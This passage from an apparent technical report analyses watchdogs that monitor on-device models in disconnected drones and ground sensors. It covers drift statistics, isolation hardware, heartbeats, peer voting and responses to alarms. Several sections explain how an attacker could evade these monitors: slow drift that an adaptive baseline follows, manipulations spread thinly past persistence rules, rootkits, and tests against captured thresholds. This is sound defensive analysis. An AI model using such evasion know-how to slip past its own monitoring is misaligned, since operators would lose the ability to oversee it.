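Text follows a similar pattern. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's Raspberry Pi system withheld an answer when the best passage in its document store was too unlike the question. This similarity score separated answerable questions from off-topic ones with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC was only 0.68 when the question was on topic but the documents didn't contain the answer.

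All the image tests use unfamiliar subjects, not adversarial inputs. They are a reasonable guide to how a watchdog would handle new vehicles and odd scenes, but only indirect evidence of how it would handle an attack, particularly one designed to keep the score normal.

### Separate anomaly detectors and their running costs

A watchdog that cannot read the model's activations needs its own neural network to judge frames. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) tested several such detectors for factory inspection on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer with a graphics processor, and on a Raspberry Pi. On the Jetson, the well-known method PatchCore took 119 milliseconds per image, while DINOSaur, the paper's preferred method, took 91.6.

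Other detectors were slower or did not work. One took nearly a second per image on both devices. Another ran out of graphics memory on the Jetson and took 3.7 seconds on the Raspberry Pi. The fastest on the Raspberry Pi took 560 milliseconds but performed near chance.

At ten frames a second, DINOSaur would occupy a Jetson about 92% of the time, leaving little time for the classifier. Checking every tenth frame would reduce that to about 9%. The watchdog would then miss many brief manipulations, but it could still track changes that last minutes.

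### Comparing a batch with the baseline

A batch of frames can reveal a change that no single frame does. If 2% of frames normally score below 0.5, one low score is little evidence of a change, but 40 low scores in the last 200 frames are hard to explain by chance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells security staff to write detection rules for shifts in the distribution of outputs, and two standard statistical tests can detect such shifts on the device.

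The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of values of one measure, such as confidence. F(v) is the share of baseline values at or below v, and G(v) is the same share in the live batch. The test finds the largest gap between them:

D = max_v |F(v) − G(v)|

With n baseline values and m live ones, the watchdog raises an alarm if D exceeds c√((n + m)/(nm)). The constant c is 1.36 for a 5% false alarm rate and 1.95 for 0.1%. With 1,000 baseline frames and 200 live ones, the limits are about 0.105 and 0.151. If snow raises the share of frames below 0.5 from 2% to 20%, D is at least 0.18, which exceeds both limits.

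Rare manipulation is much harder to find this way. If an attacker affects 1% of frames, the underlying gap cannot exceed 0.01, however much those frames change. Even with a very large baseline, the watchdog would need over 18,000 live frames to bring the 5% limit down to 0.01, which would take over five hours at one frame a second.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one measure at a time, so it would miss a change in how two activations vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of activations. It uses a function k that gives a high value for two similar lists and a value near zero for very different ones:

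MMD² = mean k(b, b′) + mean k(l, l′) − 2 · mean k(b, l)

Here b and b′ are different baseline frames, and l and l′ are different live frames. If both sets come from the same population, similarity within each set should match similarity between them, so the result should be close to zero.

The comparison adds little computation if the watchdog runs it occasionally. With 1,000 stored lists of 512 activations, which take up about two megabytes, and a batch of 200 frames, the watchdog compares about 220,000 pairs. This takes roughly 110 million multiplications, well under a tenth of the work of one ResNet-18 inference. The operators can calculate the similarities within the baseline beforehand and set the limit from batches recorded on normal flights.

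Real batches are better than a textbook formula for setting limits. The formula assumes that frames are independent, so its limits would be too tight for consecutive video.

### A second model that checks the outputs

The watchdog can also run a smaller model on the same task and compare answers. *A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation of Machine Learning-as-a-Service Inference* (Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example with detailed tests, Fides, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023. Fides is designed for customers who send images to a nearby server they do not fully trust. The server runs the main model normally and a smaller copy inside a trusted execution environment. In one pairing, the main model had 66.7 million weights and the smaller one 5.3 million.

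The smaller model learns from the larger one's full list of probabilities, so the two usually spread probability over similar labels. Comparing only their top labels would raise too many alarms, because the models sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong. Kumar and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the two lists of probabilities. An attack on the main model increased this distance where the models normally agreed, but tended to reduce it where they normally disagreed. No single threshold can handle both cases, so the researchers trained a small network to recognise attacks, using examples generated by another network.

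Across three image collections and three types of model, this network was right 91.15% of the time on average. On ImageNet, accuracy ranged from 76% to 89% depending on the attack, and was lowest when the attacker took the detector into account in forging probabilities. These figures count both missed attacks and false alarms as errors. If the average errors were split evenly between the two, about 9% of normal results would set off an alarm.

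The network ran in under 260 microseconds on a phone, an Arm device and a desktop computer. That time excludes the second model, which ran on a powerful server. In one of the three pairings, the protected second model took 0.178 seconds longer than the unprotected main model on the same processor. A drone would need enough time and memory to run both models on board.

The protection also depends on where the attacker interferes. In Fides, the customer's image reaches the second model intact, and all attacks happen on the server. These attacks resemble malware on the drone that changes the main model or its labels. But a pattern painted on a lorry reaches both models through the same camera, and a small model trained to imitate the large one may well make the same mistake.

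Language models have a similar difficulty. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used a second model to check whether the retrieved passages supported each answer, but this added little. Their smallest model benefited more from a much simpler rule that replaced malformed outputs, such as a citation with no answer, with a refusal. The share of its given answers that were wrong fell from 81% to 46%, with no observed loss of correct ones.

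### Adding up small deviations

A change may be too slight to push any single reading past a sensible threshold but still persist for hours. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which quality engineers have used since the 1950s, adds such deviations together:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ0 − k)

The sum S_t starts at zero. The latest reading is x_t, μ0 is its average in the baseline, and k is an allowance that the rule subtracts each time. The watchdog raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. In normal operation, repeatedly subtracting k brings the sum back towards zero, so an occasional high reading soon loses its effect.

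Suppose a ground sensor averages its activation distance over each minute, and the operators express the result in standard deviations from the baseline average, so μ0 is zero. With k = 0.5, readings of 0.3, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.2 give sums of 0, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.2. Bourazas's university course *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift that matters most, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

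Raising the limit h reduces false alarms but delays detection. The first three rows of the table use average run lengths from *XCHART Statement*, a documentation page for the SAS statistics software. The last row uses an approximation from Bourazas.

| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Time to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Time to detect a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 hours | 8.4 minutes | 27 minutes |
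| 5 | 15.5 hours | 10.4 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 6 | 42.6 hours | 12.4 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 11.1 | 300 days | About 23 minutes | About 2.5 hours |

For h = 5, the documentation gives 931 readings between false alarms and 10.4 to detection, close to the approximation's 938 and 10.3. Raising h from 5 to 11.1 makes false alarms more than 400 times rarer and only about doubles the time to detect the larger shift. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, while the detection delay grows roughly in proportion to it.

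This is an excellent trade-off if the assumptions hold, including that the baseline is accurate. If harmless cold raises every reading by a quarter of a standard deviation, the watchdog with h = 5 gives a false alarm every 2.4 hours on average instead of every 15.5.

Another assumption is that readings are independent of each other. In an example from Bourazas, a rule averaged 200 readings between false alarms, but only 38 when half of each reading's deviation carried over to the next. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the one before it and apply the rule to the prediction errors.

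The number of readings before a false alarm also varies widely. In a simulation by SigmaXL, a software company, the average was 370, but half of the runs ended within 255. An early alarm on a drone's first flight is therefore poor evidence that the operators chose the wrong limit.

The rule above only detects increases, but an attack might make the frames look more ordinary than usual. A second sum can track decreases, but this doubles the false alarms. With both sums and h = 5, the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives 465 readings between false alarms. Raising the limit slightly restores the original interval.

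After the flight, the base can also use the sum to get a rough idea of which of the drone's reports to distrust. Bourazas estimates that a change began just after the sum was last at zero.

### When nearly every alarm is false

A disconnected device could hardly use a monitor that only just met Campbell's targets. A ground sensor that makes one decision a second makes 2,592,000 in thirty days. If the watchdog flags 5% of normal decisions, it raises about 130,000 false alarms in that time, or one every 20 seconds.

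Suppose an attacker manipulates one input in 10,000, which is 259 over the mission. With 90% detection, the watchdog flags 233 of them. The chance that a given alarm is true follows from Bayes' rule, where d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and m the share of inputs that the attacker manipulates:

dm / (dm + f(1 − m)) = 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.049995) ≈ 0.18%

Roughly one alarm in 560 is real. Catching all 259 would raise that only to about one in 500, so the false alarm rate has to come down. For half the alarms to be real at 90% detection, the watchdog could flag only about one normal input in 11,000.

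Campbell intended the targets for federal agencies, which would measure false positives weekly from production traffic. An agency with analysts can sort through alarms, or at least change the threshold after a bad week, but the ground sensor can do neither. If every alarm switches off its model, the sensor will spend the whole month in fallback mode.

### Persistence rules and combined signals

The watchdog can ignore single flags and wait for several close together. Take the same ground sensor, divide its decisions into blocks of five seconds, and raise an alarm only when at least four of the five inputs in a block are suspicious. If flags on normal inputs are independent, the false alarm rate per block is:

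5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00003

Over the 518,400 blocks in thirty days, the rule would raise about 16 false alarms instead of 130,000. It detects 92% of blocks in which the attacker manipulates all five inputs. If the 259 manipulated inputs were grouped into about 52 such blocks, about 75% of alarms would be true.

The rule rarely catches isolated manipulation. If the attacker spreads the same 259 inputs thinly over the month, hardly any block contains two of them, and the watchdog misses nearly all of them. These misses are acceptable when one wrong label does little harm, as with a drone that needs several matching frames before it changes course. The rule is a poor choice where a single decision can open a valve.

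The figure of 16 false alarms also depends on flags being independent from one input to the next, which they are not in real video. A low sun that makes one frame look strange will still be there a second later. Suppose the watchdog still flags 5% of normal inputs, but a flag on one raises the chance of a flag on the next to 80%. The same rule then produces about 16,000 false alarms, and only about 0.3% of alarms are true.

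Designers should measure how long harmless disturbances last in recorded data and make the watchdog wait longer than that. A CUSUM can apply such a rule without fixed blocks. For a rise in the share of flagged inputs from 5% to 15%, Bourazas's formula for yes-or-no data gives an allowance of 0.092. Each flagged input then adds 0.908 to the sum, and each normal one subtracts 0.092.

Counting flags alone does not work, because false alarms accumulate. Davalas and colleagues store suspicious samples in a buffer and treat a full buffer as a signal to update the model. At a 5% false alarm rate and one frame a second, a 100-sample buffer would fill in about 33 minutes even if nothing were wrong. That may be tolerable when a full buffer prompts human review, as they intend, but it would make a bad alarm for an isolated drone.

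Combining different signals can help with short manipulations. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of manipulated inputs and wrongly flag 5% of normal ones, and the watchdog acts only when both flag the same input. If the detectors are independent for both normal and manipulated inputs, the false alarm rate falls to 0.25%, detection falls to 81%, and about 3% of alarms are true. Requiring a third such detector to agree raises the share of true alarms to about 37% and lowers detection to 73%.

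If their errors have a correlation ρ, two detectors with false alarm rate f both flag a normal input with probability:

f² + ρf(1 − f)

At ρ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate is 2.6% instead of 0.25%, so the ground sensor would have about 68,000 false alarms in thirty days rather than 6,500. Even if detection stayed at 81%, only about 0.3% of alarms would be true, so the extra detector would achieve very little.

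Confidence and activation distance are likely to be correlated, because both come from the same network processing the same frame, and snow can distort both. They can also miss the same attacks, just as nearly all of Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's planted answers passed three checks that relied on the same retrieved passages. A measurement with different weaknesses, such as a radar's estimate of the vehicle's length, would complement the camera better.

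### Frozen and adaptive baselines

A frozen baseline stays as the operators recorded it, so it will flag winter if they recorded it in July. An adaptive baseline follows the conditions in the field, typically by moving its average a small step λ towards each new reading:

μ_t = μ_(t−1) + λ(x_t − μ_(t−1))

With one reading a minute and λ = 1/1,440, the average reflects roughly the past day. After a sudden snowfall, it moves about two-thirds of the way to the new level within a day, and the alarms gradually stop.

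The adaptive average will follow an attacker's changes just as readily. If an attacker raises the readings by r each minute, the average ends up r/λ behind. If the readings rise by 0.1 standard deviations a day, the average lags by only 0.1 standard deviations. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 11.1 would then raise an alarm about once every 40 days, so the manipulation has a good chance of going undetected for the whole month, by which time it has moved the readings by three standard deviations.

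With a frozen baseline, the same CUSUM would have an offset of 0.5 to detect by the fifth day. At that offset it raises an alarm in about two and a half hours on average, so the operators could expect an alarm within about five days. Letting the adaptive baseline learn only from readings that raised no alarm would not help much here, because a slow manipulation may never raise one.

Adaptation can also damage a detector without any attacker. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, EfficientAD was much faster than the alternatives, taking 34.7 milliseconds per image on the Jetson, but its detection collapsed as it continued to learn new tasks. DINOSaur, which updates a stored selection of examples instead of retraining its network, still detected defects. The new tasks were new factory products, so the tests do not show how either method would handle gradual changes such as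 snow, or deliberate manipulation.

In Davalas and colleagues' system, the device stores suspicious samples, an expert labels them in the cloud, and the retrained model returns to the device. The expert's labelling makes it harder for an attacker to teach the system something false, but it requires a connection.

A disconnected watchdog can instead keep a frozen reference alongside the adaptive baseline. It compares each reading with the adaptive average, using a tight limit to catch sudden changes. It also compares the adaptive average with the frozen reference, using a wider limit to catch gradual drift. If the wider limit is two standard deviations, the slow attacker in the example reaches it after about three weeks and cannot go further without triggering an alarm.

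The extra storage and computation are small. The frozen reference for a single score consists of an average and a spread, and the one for the batch of activations described earlier takes up another two megabytes. A more serious drawback is that harmless changes will still exceed the wider limit. Snow that raises the readings by three standard deviations would exceed the tight limit almost at once and the wider one after a little over a day.

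Widening the outer limit to four standard deviations would stop snow from triggering an alarm, but it would also let the slow attacker continue undetected for the whole thirty-day mission. Separate frozen references for summer and winter reduce this conflict because the outer limit can stay narrow. If the device encounters conditions that none of its references cover, it should keep the old reference until the operators can inspect the new data and sign a replacement.

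## Protecting the watchdog from the device it monitors

A frozen reference is only useful while nobody can rewrite it. If the watchdog runs on the drone's main computer, malware that can edit the model can probably edit the watchdog's limits too, and then every check will pass. The two can fail together through anything they share:

- Memory: anyone who can write to the model's memory may also be able to overwrite the baseline, or replace the watchdog with a program that always reports a pass.
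- Sensors: a painted lorry or a dirty lens gives the model and the watchdog the same misleading picture.
- Power: a voltage drop can stop both, and a deliberate glitch can make both miscalculate.
- Update keys: somebody with the signing key can issue an altered model along with a new baseline that matches it.

Running the watchdog elsewhere on the drone protects its memory but does not protect against a stolen signing key. Campbell wants several people, representing command, legal and safety staff, to sign the rules for each mission. The same approach would suit the signed list that covers the model and its baseline. If the drone requires two signatures and different people hold the keys, an attacker cannot forge the list with one stolen key.

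### Where the watchdog can run

#### A process on the same system

The simplest watchdog is another program running under the same operating system as the model. It can read the model file, the camera frames and the outputs, and adds no overhead beyond the checks themselves. It keeps working if the model crashes, a painted pattern fools the model, or an attacker breaks into the model's program without gaining control of the operating system.

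An attacker who controls the operating system can give false information to a watchdog that relies on it to list running programs or read files. In *RealmEye*, Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used Diamorphine, a real rootkit (malware that hides inside an operating system), to conceal a test program. The program was still running, but the usual commands for listing programs no longer showed it.

#### A hypervisor partition

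A hypervisor can divide one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The model runs in one and the watchdog in another, and the hypervisor lets the watchdog read the memory and processor registers of the model's machine. Researchers first proposed this technique, virtual machine introspection, in 2003. A rootkit in the model's machine cannot alter the watchdog, and the watchdog reads memory directly instead of relying on the compromised operating system.

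However, the watchdog receives raw bytes and has to determine what they represent, so the baseline needs to include a way to find the weights in memory. The arrangement also fails if an attacker takes over the hypervisor.

The closest working example is the layer-sampling system of Zhang and colleagues, although it still trusts the main operating system. Its monitor had 512 megabytes of the board's 16 gigabytes of memory and used four processor threads. Checking every 100 tokens raised the energy used per token by about 7%, in addition to the 8–9% delay. Kiri and colleagues point out that microcontrollers like those in ground sensors lack the memory-management hardware that a hypervisor needs, so they could not run such a system.

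#### Arm TrustZone

TrustZone, a feature of many Arm processors, provides a trusted execution environment by separating a "secure world" from the "normal world" where the main operating system runs. Software in the secure world can read the memory of both worlds, while software in the normal world can read only its own. A watchdog in the secure world could therefore hash the model in normal-world memory, and a compromised operating system could not alter the watchdog.

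Secure memory is limited. *GUARANTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a common implementation on larger chips has 16 to 64 mebibytes. The microcontroller board that Kiri and colleagues used has 64 kilobytes, less than the size of its 76-kilobyte model. 64 kilobytes is enough for hashes and thresholds, but often not for a second neural network.

The secure world on larger chips also has its own operating system, which attackers have compromised many times. Siby and colleagues cite one version with about 210,000 lines of code, including the software that switches between worlds. More code usually means more exploitable mistakes. Kiri and colleagues keep inference code out of the secure world by running it in normal memory that the secure world locks while it runs. This cut the secure code from 34,865 lines to 1,523. A watchdog could run its image-handling code the same way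 and keep only its keys, timer and final comparison in the secure world.

#### Arm CCA

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds protected virtual machines called realms. The hypervisor gives a realm memory and processor time but cannot read the realm's contents. A realm can use as much memory as the device can spare, which removes TrustZone's main limitation.

Siby and colleagues ran an image classifier in a realm. One inference took 62% more instructions than in an ordinary virtual machine, and starting the realm took about 27 times as many. These results come from Arm's simulator, which counts instructions correctly but does not predict running time. The count for the ordinary machine had a standard deviation of about a fifth of its average, so the 62% is a rough figure. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi,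 Maheri and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in the same simulator, from small image classifiers to a chat model with 1.1 billion weights, using tracing tools to count instructions. The overhead was at most 22%.

Both experiments protected the model, but a watchdog outside the model's realm cannot check its weights, because neither ordinary software nor, by default, another realm can read a realm's memory. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) changed the CCA firmware so that realms can share protected memory after verifying each other. Sharing a language model this way reduced the system's memory use by 17% to 44%. *CAEC* was designed for cooperating services, but a watchdog in one realm could use it to read a model in another.

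Qu and colleagues instead put the monitor in the firmware that manages the realms. The monitor can pause a realm and read its memory and registers. It found the program Diamorphine had hidden and the operating-system functions it had altered. The firmware can also set the timing of checks, so a compromised hypervisor cannot signal malware to restore a clean state before a check.

This monitor was built to find rootkits and would be slow at checking a model. Reading eight bytes took 1,061 processor cycles in simulation. At that rate, reading a 16-megabyte classifier would take about two billion cycles, or roughly two seconds at one gigahertz, if real hardware behaved the same way. A version for checking models would need to read larger blocks.

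A realm also leaves some gaps. The hypervisor can refuse to run the realm, which would stop a watchdog inside it. In the experiment by Siby and colleagues, images reached the model through an unprotected folder, where malware could alter them. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that CCA does not by itself protect the memory of a separate graphics processor, though research prototypes have extended it to accelerators. Qu and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no commercial CCA hardware was available, so operators cannot yet rely on CCA for a drone.

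#### A separate microcontroller

Campbell lists a dedicated microcontroller, TrustZone and a hypervisor as options, but does not choose between them. A microcontroller has its own processor and memory, so an attacker who fully controls the main computer still cannot rewrite the watchdog, provided that the main computer cannot install updates on the microcontroller.

The watchdog can observe only what its wiring carries. Designers might connect it to the storage chip that holds the model, to the main computer's outputs and to a second sensor. The watchdog normally cannot read the main computer's working memory, and malware could falsify any hash that the main computer sends. It can still send randomly chosen reference inputs and compare the answers.

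Campbell cites a datasheet figure of 165 milliwatts for an active Cortex-M4, which is negligible beside a drone's motors but matters on a ground sensor. He estimates that security functions would use about 3 joules a day, or 0.3% of the energy budget, which implies a total of roughly 1,000 joules a day for the whole sensor. At 165 milliwatts, 3 joules would run the processor for only 18 seconds. A 50-millisecond watchdog cycle every second would need about 710 joules a day, most of the sensor's total. Campbell also limits security to less than 10% of the budget, which would allow only one cycle about every seven seconds even if no other security function used any power.

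#### An external measuring device

A power recorder, like the one Paul and Zuzak used, is the furthest removed from the model's software, and malware on the main processor cannot edit its readings. But it measures only electrical activity, so it cannot show whether a label is plausible.

It also needs the device to run a fixed input at each check. As with reference inputs, an attacker who can store two models on the device could switch to the approved one for the test.

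### Projected and measured running costs

Campbell projects that the watchdog cycle alone would take about 50 milliseconds on a microcontroller (a Cortex-M4) and 10 on an application processor (a Cortex-A53). Checking the mission rules, setting the level of autonomy and writing a log entry bring the total of the listed times to 62 and 12.5 milliseconds, which he rounds up to about 65 and 15 per decision. At ten frames a second, the 15-millisecond total would leave the application processor 85 milliseconds per frame for the classifier.

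Measurements by Kiri and colleagues allow a rough check of Campbell's projection. Their 76-kilobyte model took 1.16 seconds at 110 megahertz. Suppose each weight takes one byte, and time is proportional to model size and inversely proportional to clock speed. A network with 10,000 weights would then take about 100 milliseconds at the 168 megahertz Campbell assumes, which is twice his projection. Networks of the same size can need very different amounts of calculation, so the comparison supports only the order of magnitude.

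| Placement and source | Memory | Added time | Added power or energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-M4, Campbell | Not given | 50 ms per watchdog cycle | 165 mW while active | Projected time, datasheet power |
| Cortex-A53, Campbell | Not given | 10 ms per watchdog cycle | Not given | Projected |
| Hypervisor partition, Zhang and colleagues | 512 MB | 8.3% to 9.3% per token | 7.0% to 7.3% per token | Measured |
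| TrustZone microcontroller, Kiri and colleagues | 64 KB available | 0.83 ms per inference, plus 230 ms to sign | Not given | Measured |
| CCA realm, Siby and colleagues | 300 to 400 MB in start-up tests | 62% more instructions | Not given | Simulated |
| CCA realm, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues | 300 to 3,650 MB | Up to 22% more instructions | Not given | Simulated |
| CCA firmware, Qu and colleagues | Not given | About 0.5 ms per command, plus the check | Not given | Simulated |
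| Power recorder, Paul and Zuzak | One template per device | Five inferences per check | Not given | Measured |

The TrustZone and realm rows show the overhead of isolating a model, and a watchdog's checks would add to it. Only Zhang and colleagues measured isolation and repeated checking together, so their measurement is the best guide for a drone with a capable processor. There is no comparable measurement here for a separate microcontroller.

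### Heartbeat timers

An isolated watchdog can still stop running. A common safeguard is a heartbeat, a regular message that a component sends to show it is working. Each message restarts a countdown, and if the countdown reaches zero, the device responds as though a check had failed.

Zhang and colleagues use a protected timer to check that the main system takes part in scheduled checks. If the main system does not, the hypervisor halts the applications. The watchdog needs its own timer elsewhere, such as on the flight controller, particularly if the watchdog runs in a realm that the hypervisor can stop.

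Malware can easily imitate a heartbeat that is only a simple pulse. A better heartbeat works like remote attestation. The flight controller sends a fresh challenge, and the watchdog returns it with the latest check result and an authentication code. The main computer must not have the key for that code.

Suppose the watchdog sends one message a second, and a busy processor delays 1% of them past the deadline. If the delays are independent and two missed messages in a row trigger a response, a healthy watchdog will trigger a false response about every 2.8 hours. Requiring three in a row extends the interval to about 12 days and adds only a second to the response time. In practice, one long calculation may delay several messages, so designers should set the limit from tests on a busy device.

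### Clocks and counters that only count up

A heartbeat needs only a short timer, but expiry dates need a reliable clock, as does Campbell's authority decay, which removes permissions over time. Turning the clock back could make expired packages and permissions valid again.

A clock can also go wrong without an attacker. If its backup battery fails, it may restart at 1 January 1970. Software that subtracts the time of the last outside verification from the current time then gets about minus 56 years. If the software checks only whether the result is less than 24 hours, it will grant full permissions.

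Under Campbell's rule, the device treats any clock reading earlier than the start time in the signed mission package as a sign of tampering. It then enters safe mode, in which it stops acting autonomously and waits for manual control or recovery. A drone with a dead clock battery therefore loses its autonomy but doesn't gain permissions by mistake.

The rule does not catch an attacker who sets the clock back to a time after the mission started. Suppose a mission starts at 08:00 on Monday and most of the device's permissions have expired by Thursday. If an attacker then sets the clock back to 09:00 on Monday, the device accepts the time and restores full permissions.

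To prevent this, the device has to remember the latest time it has reached. A monotonic counter, which hardware allows to go up but never down, protects that record. The procedure could work like this:

1. Every ten minutes, the watchdog saves the time and the next counter value with an authentication code, then raises the counter to that value.
2. After a restart, it compares the saved value with the hardware counter. If an attacker has restored an older record, its value will be too low.
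3. It then compares the clock with the saved time and enters safe mode if the clock is earlier.

A power cut between saving the record and raising the counter leaves the record one ahead of the counter, which the watchdog can safely accept. An attacker can now turn the clock back by less than ten minutes at a time. However, the counter does not measure elapsed time, so an attacker could still stop the clock by disconnecting its battery, or hold it back with repeated small changes.

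Campbell therefore also calls for a clock that detects physical interference, and for checking it against satellite time and other devices when these are available. An attacker can forge the satellite signal, so it should be used with caution. If a device lacks protected clocks and counters, he advises against relying on authority decay and recommends giving the device minimal permissions from the start.

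### Watching by peers

Other drones can monitor a suspect drone from separate hardware, so nothing has to be added to it. They can compare its movements, its clock and its labels for the same road with their own, but they cannot read its memory. Campbell uses this approach for his swarm of four to eight drones and proposes a k-of-n vote, in which at least k of the n members must agree, but he does not choose a value for k.

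Suppose seven drones (n = 7) vote on whether one of them is compromised, a verdict needs k votes, and an attacker controls c of the seven. The attacker can cause a false verdict if c is at least k. The attacker can block a true verdict if c is at least n − k + 1, because fewer than k honest drones remain.

| Votes required out of seven | Captured drones needed to cause a false verdict | Captured drones needed to block a true verdict |
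|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |

Requiring four votes gives equal protection against both attacks. Jamming upsets this balance because a drone out of contact cannot vote. If two honest drones lose contact, two captured drones can block a verdict by withholding their votes.

Each drone also needs its own signing key. With one shared key, capturing a single drone would let the attacker forge all seven votes. A captured drone could also send different votes to different drones, so each drone should forward the signed votes it receives to the others, which exposes any contradiction.

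These numbers account for captured drones but leave out errors by uncaptured ones. Suppose each drone's model has a 10% chance of mislabelling a lorry. If the errors were independent, at least four of seven drones would be wrong only 0.27% of the time. If all seven run the same model and have nearly the same view, they will tend to be wrong together, so the figure could be close to 10%. A painted pattern that causes one drone to mislabel the lorry might do the same to all of them, and the vote would then confirm the wrong label. A vote is more informative when the drones have different viewing angles and sensors and run independently trained models.

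### When an enemy captures the device

An enemy with the drone on a workbench can read its storage chips, cut the wires to its watchdog, disturb its power supply, or try to extract its keys. Both Kiri et al. and Qu et al. exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their security claims. CCA encrypts realm memory outside the processor, which makes it harder to read from the memory chips but does not defend against every laboratory attack.

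Capture also endangers the rest of the fleet. The enemy may learn the baseline and thresholds, then test patterns against the captured watchdog until one raises no alarm. The drone has to decrypt the baseline to use it, so encryption helps only while the key stays secret.

Campbell proposes a separate package of rules for each platform, and a ground sensor that erases its keys when it detects tampering. His targets are to detect more than 99% of tampering and erase the keys every time, but he has not tested whether a device can meet them. The detector also needs a backup power source to work after someone removes the main battery, and it should not erase the keys after every hard landing.

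Thresholds are harder to vary between drones than keys or reference images, because drones of the same type behave similarly. One drone's thresholds are therefore a good guide to the others'. After a capture, operators should assume the enemy knows the model and the thresholds, revoke the lost drone's keys, and replace the exposed reference images. Drones without a link will not receive these changes until they reconnect or land.

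## What the watchdog does after an alarm

Nobody can read a jammed drone's alarms, so the watchdog has to respond on its own. The right response depends on the cause, because reloading the model repairs a damaged copy but does not help if snow caused the alarm. The watchdog therefore needs a rough diagnosis first, which it can get by comparing the results of its different checks.

### Reading the checks together

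The table combines the results of the hash check, the reference inputs and the live-data monitor.

| Hashes | Reference inputs | Live data | Likeliest explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Pass | Normal | No change, or a change that none of the checks covers |
| Match | Pass | Shifted | Drift, a failing sensor or adversarial input |
| Match | Fail | Normal | Altered software that is not on the list, a processor fault, or too tight a tolerance |
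| Match | Fail | Shifted | Altered software or a processor fault that also affects live frames |
| Differ | Pass | Normal | A memory fault or small edit that spares the tested inputs, or a backdoor whose trigger has not appeared |
| Differ | Pass | Shifted | An edit designed to spare the reference inputs, or a memory fault that coincides with a change of weather |
| Differ | Fail | Normal | An altered or damaged model whose errors do not show in the live averages |
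| Differ | Fail | Shifted | A replaced or badly damaged model |

A failed hash check is the most informative result because it points to alteration or a memory fault rather than a change in the weather. If only the live data have shifted, the model is probably the approved one and the cause lies in the sensor or whatever it is observing.

The results of the three checks need to come from about the same time. If the last full hash is eight minutes old, an attacker may have altered the model since. When the live monitor raises an alarm, the watchdog should therefore repeat the other two checks before attributing the alarm to the weather.

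A second live monitor can narrow down the cause of an alarm. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) put one monitor on a system's inputs and another on its outputs. In their example, an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. A worn camera makes the images grainier but leaves the aircraft's deviations from the line much the same, so only the input monitor should respond. A new airport changes both the images and the deviations, so both monitors should respond.

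Each monitor trains a small neural network to tell recent samples from older ones. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess. The monitor turns the number of correct guesses, S_n, among n samples into a score:

M_n = e^(S_n) / ((1 + e)/2)^n

A correct guess multiplies the score by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 100, which takes at least 13 samples. If nothing has changed, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. By contrast, a CUSUM with a fixed limit will eventually raise a false alarm.

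In simulation, the monitors detected added camera noise after 15 samples on average and a new airport after 22. Over 100 repetitions, they identified the right cause every time and raised no false alarms. However, the tests did not include an attacker. A pattern that makes the model classify lorries as buses changes the labels as well as the images, so the method might well misdiagnose the attack as a new environment. The suggested remedies, replacing the sensor or retraining on new data, also have to wait until the drone returns.

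### Where the signals cannot decide

For a machine with known equations of motion, it is sometimes possible to distinguish a fault from an attack. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, start from this model:

ẋ = Ax + Bu + η

Here x is the machine's state, ẋ is how fast it changes, u is the command to the motors, and η is an unexplained push. Matrix A describes how the machine moves by itself, and B describes how commands affect it. An attacker who injects false commands can only push in the directions that B allows. Engineers describe the directions of known faults with another matrix, E. The method estimates η and calculates:

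M = (distance from η to B's directions) − (distance from η to E's directions)

A negative M indicates an attack and a positive M a fault. The method correctly identified one simulated attack and one simulated fault. But if a fault could push the machine in the same direction as the attack, M is zero and can't distinguish the two. Roy and Dey call such attacks "fault-mimicking". They assume that the attacker does not tamper with the sensors and that faults and attacks never occur at the same time.

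An image classifier has no comparable equations. Nobody can list every way in which snow, glare and dirt affect its activations, and an attacker can choose a pattern that the watchdog could mistake for glare. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) warns of the opposite mistake, that a fault-detection method adapted to find attacks can report an ordinary fault as an attack.

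A hash check fails in the same way whether a failing chip or an attacker changed the model. To help distinguish the two, the watchdog can load a fresh copy of the model into a different part of memory. A random error will probably not recur, and a faulty memory cell will not affect a copy stored elsewhere. If the new copy also changes, particularly in the same layer, continuing interference is the better explanation.

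When two causes remain possible, the watchdog should choose a response that is acceptable for both. For example, if the cause could be either snow or a hostile pattern, the drone should stop relying on the camera's labels for a while but keep its keys, because neither cause is a good reason to erase them.

### Responses from mild to severe

The watchdog has five main options:

- Reject one input. The drone discards a suspicious frame and waits for the next one. At ten frames a second this costs very little, but it does not help if every frame looks strange.
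- Restrict actions. The model keeps running, but the drone no longer acts on some of its outputs. It might record a label without changing course because of it.
- Reload an approved copy. This repairs memory faults and edits to the running model. It does not remove the attacker's access, so repeated reloads should lead to a more severe response.
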